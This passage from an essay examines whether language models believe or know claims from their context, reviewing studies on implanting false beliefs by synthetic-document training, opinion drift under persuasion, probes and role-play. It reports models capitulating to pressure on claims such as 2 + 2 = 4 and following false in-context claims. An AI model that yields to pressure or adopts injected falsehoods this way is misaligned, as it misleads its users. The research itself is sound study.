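Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim. Their probe seems to have responded partly to how unusual a text is, and the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do.

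The case against belief in prompted claims therefore rests mainly on the challenges, which are an odd test of belief. A prompted model has one text in favor of the claim, while a trained model has seen 40,000. Someone who gives up a claim after a correction may well have believed it until then, and by Helton's test a claim that survives every challenge looks less like a belief. The system prompt about finetuning is also just more text in the context, so a prompted model may simply be following one of two conflicting instructions. The debate is a fairer test because it offers reasons.

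The experiments show that models hold claims from a prompt less firmly than claims they were trained on. Slocum and colleagues go further and write that the prompted model "knows" the statements are false. The results from their own ordinary probe count against that, at least for the more plausible claims.

A model can hold a deep belief, in this sense, without good grounds for it. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented institutions or none at all, and the model took up the claims about equally well each time. Whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another mattered much more. Paraphrases of a single text taught a model to answer direct questions, but a wide range of documents made it much better at using the claim elsewhere. Training seems to fix a claim in a model by repeating it in many settings.

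### Whether naming the source shows disbelief

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a claim in the prompt affect a model the way training on that claim would. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents about many different false claims. Each document followed a system prompt that stated its claim inside a special tag. They wanted one model to treat any new claim in the tag as something it already knew.

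The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that follow a claim in the prompt without mentioning the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about claims not covered in training, the rate was 0.09 for the unmodified model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

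The unmodified model sometimes followed the prompt, despite its low starting figure. In a separate comparison on 80 claims, 30% of its answers followed the falsehood, but only 8% did so without mentioning the prompt. On the harder tasks, such as writing code or making estimates, it almost always mentioned the prompt when it went along with a claim. The belief rate counts answers that mention the prompt as failures, because Sutradhar and Roger reason that a model that writes something like "the provided facts say" has not internalized the fact.

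People can name a source and still believe it, though. Someone who says "according to my notes, the meeting is at three" may doubt the notes, or may just want others to be able to check. Their later actions are better evidence of what they believe. If they turn up at three, they probably believed their notes.

Some of Sutradhar and Roger's results support this objection. Claims about events after a model's training data ends should be the easiest to accept, since nothing in the weights contradicts them. If citing the prompt as the source of a claim showed disbelief, models should do it least for these claims. Yet these were the claims on which the new method did worse than ordinary synthetic document training in every test. Their explanation is that the model had no other knowledge of the events, so it attributed them to the prompt. A person who believed the claim and was careful about sources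 would also say where it came from.

The larger Qwen3.6-27B raises the same problem. After training on thousands of claims, it followed new ones about 90% of the time, but the rate at which it followed them without mentioning the prompt was at most 20%. Sutradhar and Roger call most of this behavior "tag-following". The model could also believe the claims and be accurately reporting where it read them, and the belief rate can't distinguish the two.

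An answer can also pass the test if it gives the wrong source for a claim. In one example, the prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, and the trained model wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995". The model had just read this, but the answer counts as belief because it doesn't mention the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following a claim without naming the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, but they acknowledge that it may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believed.

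The pushback test is one of two other tests that don't depend on whether the model names its source. A user asks whether the claim is accurate and then insists twice that reliable sources contradict it. The unmodified model asserted the false claim throughout in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the model trained on many claims and 55% after reinforcement learning. Models trained on documents about the single claim being tested did so even more often. The 0.6% is a share of all conversations, including those in which the unmodified model rejected the claim at once, so it doesn't show how often pushback changed that model's answer.

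The other test used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model's internal state is close to producing. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong" just after the model read a claim. In the unmodified model, the average was 0.534 for a false claim and 0.007 for a true one. In the model trained on many claims, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. So the unmodified model seems to register that a claim is false even when it answers as if the claim were true. This is better evidence of disbelief than its tendency to name the prompt.

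Training also lowered the reading for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so it may have weakened the model's response to falsehood in general. Before reinforcement learning, the reading for a claim did not predict whether the model would maintain that claim under pushback.

These tests also relied largely on claims that the model had reason to reject, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that doubts this after reading it in a prompt is reasoning well, and its doubt is weak evidence of how it would treat a plausible notice about an unfamiliar museum.

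Training a model to accept a falsehood can also make it more likely to accept other falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The unmodified model gave an average probability of 0.008 that they were real. Models trained on documents about one false claim gave 0.343, and the model trained on many tagged claims gave 0.116. The training hardly changed the models' confidence in real things.

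### Opinions that drift as text accumulates

A long conversation can change a model's answers even if nobody sets out to implant a claim. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked each model a question, gave it a long task and then asked again. They define a "belief shift" as any change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is a question, y is the model's answer and c is the text that has built up since the question was first asked. They also tested for shifts in behavior by having the model choose between actions that implied one view or the other.

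In some tasks, a second model tried to persuade the tested model over up to ten rounds, either in an open debate or with a set method, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. These tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety issues. In other tasks, the tested model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a political topic online, and the questions came from a survey of 51 political issues. The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed.

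| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

Behavior also changed, though not always by the same amount as stated answers. After a debate, GPT-5 chose a different action in 40.6% of cases. Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 40.0%, compared with 24.9% for its stated answers. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion, stated answers shifted mostly in the early rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation grew. Reading tended to move a model's stated views toward those of the text.

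A good argument should sometimes change a model's answer to a moral dilemma, and a model asked the same question twice may answer differently by chance. The smaller figures in the table are therefore hard to interpret. The large ones are not due to chance, but they don't show whether the models responded to good arguments or just to pressure.

For the reading task, Geng and colleagues tried to find out what caused the shift. On a smaller set of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases. It did so in 86.7% of cases when they blanked out the ten sentences most closely related to each question, and in 90% when they blanked out 200. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than what it says about the topic. But Grok 4 also changed its answer in 90% of cases when they gave it only the 50 most closely related sentences. In this example, either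 the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was enough by itself. A long book contains thousands of sentences, so removing 200 leaves most of its argument in place.

Political opinions are easier to change than beliefs about arithmetic. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would hold on to claims that almost nobody gives up: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They define a core belief as one that so many other beliefs depend on that a person protects it even when they can't answer an argument against it. For example, someone who loses a debate with a flat-earther normally concludes that they are bad at debating and still believes that the Earth is round.

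The study covered eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each claim was tested in five runs, using a script of up to 20 challenges. None of the challenges included evidence against the claim. In some, the user argued that the model merely repeats its training data and cannot check it. In others, the user asked the model to trust them as a friend, used its earlier concessions against it or criticized its way of arguing. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

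Every model gave in on at least one path. Older models usually did so within three to eight turns, often in response to appeals to friendship. Some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but eventually gave in to arguments about whether they could know anything at all. According to Sokol and colleagues, the models gave in only when they ran out of rebuttals, which suggests that they treated even arithmetic as a position to argue for.

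Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in if it did so in any of the five runs. They do not report how often this happened, so a model that gave in once counts the same as one that always did. Suspending judgment about arithmetic after a skeptical argument is also much less drastic than asserting that 2 + 2 = 5. The study had no human comparison group, so people might also say strange things after 20 rounds of the same treatment.

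Some of the later challenges nearly dictated the answer. One told the model to drop all caveats and state plainly, as "our shared ground", that the claim was false. A model that complies may just be following an instruction. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but they accept that their method can't rule out a model pretending without saying so.

### Truth directions that move with the context

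Internal evidence might show whether a model has accepted a falsehood it asserts. Many probes use a "truth direction", a direction in the space of a model's internal vectors that separates true statements from false ones, and measure how far along it a statement lies. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) used small models, now old, to test whether a statement's position along this direction depends on the sentences before it.

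Schouten and colleagues asked, for example, which month has the shortest period of daylight in New York, with the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. For questions of this type, one probe gave proposed answers an average probability of 0.50 without premises. With premises, the average rose to 0.78 for answers that the premises supported and fell to 0.24 for answers that they contradicted. The researchers had trained this probe only on questions without premises, so it had not learned its sensitivity to context from examples that included them.

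Unrelated or scrambled premises changed this probe's output about as much as relevant ones did, or about half as much if the probe's training questions included premises. Either irrelevant text easily disturbs the models' estimates of truth, or the probe partly measures something other than those estimates.

They also tested whether the models used these internal states by shifting the state for a premise toward falsity. The probability of conclusions that the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. This is some evidence for Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion, because how the model treated the premise affected how it treated the conclusion. In another comparison, a version of a model trained to follow instructions was more likely than the original to treat an asserted premise as true, even against its own assessment. Training a model as an assistant may therefore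 make it more likely to accept what its context asserts.

A conversation can reverse the reading altogether. In Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, the main test subject was Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights. They asked it yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded its internal state as it processed each possible answer. From these they trained a probe for factuality and calculated a margin:

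margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer and aᵢ⁻ is the false one. The margin is positive if the probe tends to score factual answers higher than false ones, and negative if it tends to score them lower.

Lampinen and colleagues first used a prompt in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a few examples the probe's margin turned negative, which suggests that the probe had been tracking the expected answer rather than the true one. They therefore retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to pick out factual answers whichever answer the prompt called for.

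The new probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the topic but had hardly changed for general science questions. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on questions about the chakra conversation fell from 77.8% to zero, but its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The chakra case is clearer because people disagree about the correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness.

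Lampinen and colleagues pasted in both conversations as if Gemma had written them, though it had written neither. A version of the consciousness conversation that Gemma really took part in had a similar effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a model with 12 billion weights and almost absent in one with 4 billion.

### Belief change or role-play

The conversation may have changed what the model took to be true, and its internal states with it, or the model may have been playing a character who says such things, with the probe tracking what was true for that character. Lampinen and colleagues favor role-play. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma processed the script, the probe's reading flipped back and forth with each change of speaker. Neither side had learned anything between turns that would justify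 a complete change of mind, so a change of role explains the pattern better.

Stories had much less effect than conversations. In one test, the user asked for a science fiction story and the model wrote one about a civilization inside the sun. Afterwards, the readings for questions about the sun barely moved. A story about a language model becoming conscious had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversation on the same subject. Both contained fictional content, but the model played a part only in the conversation. This resembles the difference between the novel and the plain notice about the Pellam Museum.

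Role-play is compatible with belief on some views of who the believer is. If characters can have beliefs, a reading that flips with the speaker might reflect two characters with stable and opposite views. Keeling and Street would probably deny that these characters have beliefs, as they do for the characters in a role-playing game. The flipping still counts against the claim that the underlying assistant changed its mind at every turn.

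Slocum and colleagues checked whether role-play could explain their results for trained models. They told an untrained model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that offered both the true and the false answer, so a high score on those tests can't establish belief. Unlike models trained on synthetic documents, though, it did poorly when it was also told to scrutinize its answers. The trained models were therefore not pretending in the way a model does on request, although training might conceivably produce a more persistent kind of pretense.

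The check is less helpful for claims in the prompt. An ordinary prompted model also does well on direct questions and worse under scrutiny, but this could be because it is pretending or because it believes the claim on weak evidence and gives it up when challenged.

An experiment could separate belief from role-play by changing the evidence and the role independently. Suppose a model reads a notice that the Pellam Museum has moved to the harbor, and plays a tour guide who relies on it. In one version, the model reads a correction withdrawing the notice while still playing the guide. In another, the role-play ends and the notice is not withdrawn. If the model believes the notice, its answers should change after the correction but not after the role-play ends. If it is only playing a part, its answers should change when the role-play ends, and before that they should depend on what the guide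 is supposed to have heard.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Lampinen and colleagues changed the model's role without adding evidence, and the probe readings changed to match it. When Schouten and colleagues changed the evidence without assigning a role, the readings mostly moved in the right direction, though irrelevant sentences moved them too. Both interpretations may be right in different cases. A model might accept a plain statement as true, but play a role when it takes a position in a dialogue.

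It is hard to be sure that a model has stopped playing a role. The instruction "Now answer as yourself" may only prompt it to play an honest assistant. Tasks with real consequences would help show whether it is pretending. For example, a model may be about to send a visitor to the harbor when the visitor can't afford a second taxi. Only a model that is pretending to believe the notice has a reason to stop. If the model drops the claim at that point, with no new evidence, it was probably pretending. If it carries on, the result is less clear, because some models may stay in character even when it does harm.

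If researchers found a second internal signal that kept marking the chakra claims as false while the model asserted them, that would strongly support role-play. If a thorough search found no such signal, belief change would become more plausible. Slocum and colleagues ran this kind of search with their stricter probes, but on implanted facts rather than positions taken in conversation. Researchers would also have to show that the signal affects what the model writes. Lampinen and colleagues read the model's states after the answer was already in place, so they could not show that those states had produced it. When they instead altered states before the answer, the same change sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the conversation.

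## Whether reading a document gives a model knowledge

Even if a model believes a notice it has read, and is not just playing a part, it may not know what the notice states. The notice could be false, and nobody can know a falsehood. It could also be true by luck, and most philosophers deny that a lucky true belief is knowledge. They disagree about what a true belief needs in order not to be lucky. The traditional answer is justification, or good reasons for the belief. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, instead require that the belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe that process.

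### Definitions of knowledge for language models

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical accounts of knowledge into definitions for language models. A model that reads a true sentence in a document may know it under some of these definitions but not others. For example, the model might read an accurate notice that the Pellam Museum has moved to the harbor.

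On the strictest definition, a model M knows p if p is true and M has a coherent belief in it, which takes three things:

1. M has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives.
2. M believes every q that follows from p.
3. M believes no q that implies that p is false.

Fierro and colleagues asked a small Llama 3 model whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. Together, the last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by this definition the model did not know that platypuses are mammals.

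By that standard people know very little, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. A looser definition, based on J. L. Austin's work, requires only that M probably gets the relevant consequences right, and Llama 3 met it. A model that reads the notice could meet it too, by sending visitors to the harbor and pointing out that Mill Street is no longer convenient for lunch. The prompted models that Slocum and colleagues tested often made such inferences.

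If knowledge is justified true belief, M also needs a rationale for p. The model can easily cite the notice, although whether models accurately report the sources of their answers is a separate problem. But a belief with a reason behind it can still be true by luck. Fierro and colleagues give an example of the kind Edmund Gettier made famous. A man sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. Similarly, a prankster might invent a notice saying that the museum has moved to the harbor in the same week that it really does move there. A model that read the notice would have a true belief and a reason for it, but not knowledge.

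On Linda Zagzebski's account, knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue. In the version for models, a model knows a claim only if the claim is true, the model believes it, and truthfulness alone motivates the belief. To test this for a claim taken from context, Fierro and colleagues suggest that evaluators use a document they know to be reliable, then examine the model's internal workings to show that its answer came from that document. But a model that copies every sentence it reads would pass this test, because the evaluators have already checked the document's reliability for it.

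In a survey of 105 people, 62% of the philosophers agreed with the virtue definition, more than with any other. When asked about current language models, 54% of the philosophers denied that they know things and 11% thought that they do. Among computer scientists, 31% denied it and 34% thought that they do.

### The Paris and Tokyo argument

A reliabilist could argue from the following example. Someone gives a model the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", asks for the capital and gets the answer "Paris". Given "The capital of France is Tokyo", the model answers "Tokyo". If it accepts both sentences equally readily, its true answer seems to depend only on which sentence it was given.

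1. A true belief is knowledge only if a reliable process produced it.
2. When the model answers "Paris" after reading the sentence, it does so by accepting whatever its context states.
3. The same process produces "Tokyo" just as readily when the context states that.
4. A process that accepts true and false sentences equally is not reliable.
5. So the model does not know, from reading the sentence, that Paris is the capital.

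The words "from reading the sentence" matter because the model almost certainly learned the capital of France in training and may know it that way. A fact missing from the weights, such as the museum's move, is a better test of whether reading gives the model knowledge.

The fourth step is too strong as it stands. Suppose that a share t of the sentences that reach the model are true, and that it accepts a true sentence with probability a and a false one with probability b. The share of its accepted sentences that are true is then

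t·a ÷ (t·a + (1 − t)·b)

If a and b are equal, this comes to t. A model that accepts everything is as reliable as its documents, so if it reads an encyclopedia that is right 99% of the time, 99% of the beliefs it forms will be true. The argument shows only that such a model doesn't improve on the reliability of what it reads.

Whether that is enough for knowledge depends on how broadly we describe the process. When a model accepts an entry from a well-edited encyclopedia, we can describe the process as accepting entries from such encyclopedias, which is reliable, or as accepting whatever appears in the context, which is unreliable because anyone can put anything there. Reliabilists have no agreed way to choose between these descriptions, a difficulty known as the generality problem.

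In an example from Goldman, a driver looks at a real barn in a district where most of the "barns" are painted fronts. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn, because the fakes nearby would have looked the same. A model that searches the open web is in a similar position if false pages on its topic are common, but a model that uses a carefully checked library is not.

Robert Nozick proposed a different condition, that a person who knows p would not have believed p if it had been false. For the model, this concerns what would happen if France had a different capital. The Tokyo example changes only the document, so it doesn't show that the model fails the condition. If the French moved their capital to Lyon, the editors of a good encyclopedia would change the entry, and the model would answer "Lyon". So even a completely credulous model can meet the condition if its source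 is good enough.

The second step is also open to challenge, because the model may be doing what the user asked. A pupil who reads a passage about a fictional France and answers the comprehension questions will write "Tokyo" without believing it. If the model is answering in the same way, its answer is not evidence of how it forms beliefs. But this objection also weakens the case for crediting the model with knowledge, because "Paris" would then be only a comprehension answer too.

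### Learning from other people's word

People also learn most capitals from books and teachers, and very few check them. Philosophers call this testimony. David Hume thought we are entitled to trust testimony only because experience has shown it is usually right. Thomas Reid thought we may trust it unless we have a reason to doubt it.

On Reid's view, the credulous model resembles a young child who hears from a teacher that Paris is the capital of France. Most people would say that the child now knows this, even though the child would have believed the teacher if she had said Tokyo. Anyone who says the model lacks knowledge because it accepts true and false sentences equally has to explain why the child is different. One possible answer is that the teacher chose what to tell the child. A search step or a developer can also choose what a model reads, but then much of the reliability belongs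 to the whole system and not to the model alone.

The comparison with adults is less favorable to models. An adult who reads that the capital of France is Tokyo will suspect a misprint, and a tourist who asks a stranger for directions will hesitate if the stranger starts giggling. Even Reid's default trust gives way when there are grounds for doubt. A model's default trust in documents is therefore an objection only if it survives clear signs of error, such as a contradiction with something the model already knows.

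### When a document contradicts training

Early experiments on such contradictions produced seemingly conflicting results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In 2023, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and models gave that answer about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites both figures and attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, since a passage with one name swapped still contains details that fit the original name.

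A more direct test supports this explanation. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false claims about topics such as capitals, authors and company founders. When they replaced a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, every model followed the false claim more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

Jeripity Venkata distinguishes three "regimes". If a model sees only a document and a question, the quality of the document should matter most. If the model has already given its own answer, how well it knows the fact matters most. If the instructions specify which source to use, they outweigh everything else. The experiments paired each of 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, with one false sentence. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The last column comes from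 a smaller set of 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Instruction to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

The first column seems to confirm the Tokyo half of the argument. Some of this deference to the document is reasonable. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and a reader who has never heard of a film has little reason to reject a sentence about its director. But four of the five models also followed at least 94% of the false sentences about the most popular third of subjects.

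The last column supports the reply that the model is following instructions. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly stopped, even though the sentence was still in the document. Their earlier answers therefore don't show that they had accepted the falsehood. But the second instruction also warned that the document "may contain errors", so it gave the models some evidence against the document as well as a different task. Even then, Llama and DeepSeek followed the false sentence more than half the time.

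The middle column shows that the models kept their own answers more often when the subject was popular. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 94.6% of the least popular subjects and 71.0% of the most popular, measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude's figures were almost the same. This is some evidence of selective trust, because models have usually seen more evidence about popular subjects in training. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers wouldn't by itself explain the difference between popular and unpopular subjects.

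Fouilhé and colleagues found that how common a country's name is had a similar effect, but only in 17 of their 31 models and not in the largest one. Bigger models also tended to keep to their trained answers more, partly because small models often haven't learned an answer at all. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a false claim in the prompt.

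In experiments by Augenstein's group, documents changed models' answers less for facts that vary over time than for facts that never change. A careful reader would defer to documents more on facts that vary, because a document that contradicts what the reader remembers is more likely to be right about who is prime minister now than about where Napoleon was born. Jeripity Venkata found no effect from how often people had edited a subject's Wikidata entry, but those questions were mostly about finished works such as films and books. Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject documents, since real search results contain fewer contradictions.

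### How wording changes the outcome

Whether a model follows a false claim in its context can depend on the claim's wording. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, using false claims about the colors of familiar things. A small Qwen model followed 90% of claims worded like "The grass is definitely purple" but only 14% of those worded like "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". While doubt about the claim had a large effect, the speaker's doubt about their own reliability had almost none. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" made a difference of only about one percentage point.

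Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of expressing a false belief, using 3,462 facts. They asked each model two yes-or-no questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. A model followed the context only if it answered yes to the false claim and no to the true one. Their measure was

context-following rate = C ÷ (C + M)

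where C counts the pairs of answers that agreed with the false claim and M counts those that agreed with the model's training. They included only facts that the model got right without the claim.

Across 16 models, appeals to authority ranked among the more persuasive ways of stating a claim, while weak claims ("might be") and reports of someone else's belief ranked among the less persuasive. That is reasonable, because "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is worse evidence than a statement from a reference book. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also persuasive, although it offers no evidence. A model that then answers "London" is probably going along with the supposition. But a formal tone, an emotional appeal and baby talk ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") also made models more likely to agree, even though none of these makes a claim more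 likely to be true.

The wording of the question can matter even more. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false claim about a country's capital. When they then asked for the capital in an ordinary question-and-answer format, the model never gave the one it had learned in training. When the prompt ended instead with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, it gave the learned capital 95% of the time. Even a paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question changed some models' choices. These tests allowed only very short answers and used no chat format, so assistants may be more consistent in normal use. Still, a single prompt can't establish whether a model accepts true and false sentences equally.

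### Context heads and memory heads

Researchers have also looked inside models for the mechanism that settles these conflicts. The attention step in each layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads in total. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that some heads in the later layers recall facts from training ("memory heads"), while others copy them from the context ("context heads").

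One study used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome" followed by a question about the capital. In the early layers, the model builds information about the words in the prompt. Information about the question then moves to the final token, where the model predicts the answer. Attention heads in later layers bring in the candidate answers. Memory heads promote Paris, which the model learned in training, while context heads promote Rome, which the prompt supplied.

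To test this account, Jin and colleagues blocked attention between particular tokens. When the model answered "Paris", preventing the final token from attending to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely. Preventing it from attending to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely, which suggests that the model was using the country's name to recall the capital. They then removed selected attention heads from eight models. Removing some heads raised the average share of answers from training from 49.7% to 93.7%, while removing others raised the average share from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

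In another result, when the prompt contained both the true sentence and the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. It no longer recalled the capital from its weights but copied it from the true sentence. Its training seems to have influenced which sentence it used, much as a reader who half remembers a fact can pick the right version out of two. In that situation, the model's answers are more reliable than the documents alone.

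Later work showed that the same head can favor memory in one prompt and context in another. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) examined the four heads in a small Gemma model whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer from the context when the conflict was a single sentence. When a coherent passage replaced the sentence, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead. For one head, removal changed the probability by +0.13 with the sentence and −0.17 with the passage. A head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers.

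Changing several heads at once also had unpredictable effects. With coherent passages, changing the best three heads raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) adds that the conflict can begin well before the later heads act. When a prompt names something in text, early attention to the context can weaken the later processing that would have retrieved the remembered fact.

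Shih and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal vectors that separated authoritative claims from doubtful ones. Swapping the values along it between matching prompts reproduced 68% of the effect of authority in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in OLMo, another open model. So the models' internal response to a claim's authority helps determine which answer they give. But nobody has yet found a direction for trust that works across different kinds of questions. A direction learned from questions about colors reproduced only 9% of the effect for questions about what things are made of, compared with 57% for one learned from questions about materials.

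These results make the test that Fierro and colleagues proposed for virtue harder to carry out. To show that a model took its answer from a reliable document, researchers would have to intervene in the particular case and see whether the answer changes. Finding an active "context head" isn't enough, since that head may be doing something else in that prompt.

### What selective trust would require

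*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for trusting documents well. A model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. It should also change its answer more when the document's claim is closer to the truth than its own answer was. Finally, it should keep an answer that was already right.

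They tested 13 models, up to GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers. The model first gave an estimate P₁. The researchers then told it that a named news outlet gave the answer as C, and the model gave a new estimate P₂. With T as the true answer, they calculated

change = |P₁ − P₂|
improvement on offer = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

The claim C was either the true answer or a third, half, two times or three times that amount. When two outlets made the same claim, models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models that started out wrong moved away from the truth slightly more often than toward it. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when shown a false claim, but it was no better than older models at favoring reliable outlets. The results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed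 what the outlet reported.

Models do have some idea of which sources are good. Their own ratings of the outlets correlated with experts' ratings at 0.41, and asking for a rating first made their later changes more selective. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap between how models judge sources and how they use them. They gave models an untrustworthy document, such as fan fiction, that contained a figure about an invented institution, and told them to ignore unreliable sources and admit ignorance if they had nothing else. Every model repeated the figure more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, although all of them could say which sources were better. The models did much better when a reliable document gave a different figure, and those that reasoned before answering did best. All of these models are now more than a year old.

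Some newer models respond strongly to a source's stated accuracy. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told four models that a source had chosen a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. As the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, the share of correct answers that Gemma 4 gave up for the wrong one rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4 hardly responded, and Qwen3 gave up about a quarter of its correct answers at every stated accuracy. Gemma's behavior may be reasonable, because it got only 59% of the questions right by itself and a source with 90% accuracy was more likely to be right. A result in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) is much harder to defend. A Gemma and a Qwen model moved toward an answer even when the prompt described its source as right 0% of the time, which by Bayes' rule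 should have ruled the answer out.

The three requirements need some adjustment before they can serve as a test of knowledge. Keeping every correct answer is too strict a requirement, since someone with a weak but correct hunch may reasonably give it up for an expert's view. A reader also can't always favor true claims over false ones. If a model has no other information about the Pellam Museum, a true notice and a well-made false one will look the same to it, as they would to anyone. It can judge such claims only by their source and text.

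A single overall rating is also not enough to judge a source well, because a good newspaper may be a poor guide to medicine. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) raises this point and cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models learned whom to trust from a record of past interactions. A model that judges sources well should trust a source more on subjects where the source has a good record, and should give little weight to tone or popularity.

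An experiment using the museum example could combine these conditions. Researchers would put true and false versions of the same notice on the museum's own website, in a short story and on a site with a record of errors. They would ask the model to plan a trip for a real visitor, so that the task was not to repeat the document, and they would word the request in many ways. If the model relied on the museum's website, checked the doubtful site's claim and ignored the story, whatever the wording, then its true belief about the museum would be due partly to its own judgment, as well as to an accurate document. The model would still go wrong if someone hacked the website and posted a convincing false notice, but so would a careful person, who can still learn from museum websites.

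## Whether a model can tell what it read from what it knew

Anyone who relies on a model's answer may want to know where it came from. If the model took the Pellam Museum's new address from the museum's own notice, a visitor can check the notice, but an address from the model's weights may be years out of date. The visitor can ask the model which source it used. Its reply is a source report, a statement about how it produced the answer, and it can be false even when the answer is true.

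### One answer, three questions

Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is Paris" in a document and then answers "Paris" when a user asks for the capital. The document supports the answer, as anyone can confirm by comparing the two. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution and points out that it doesn't depend on the model. The document would support the same answer from any other model.

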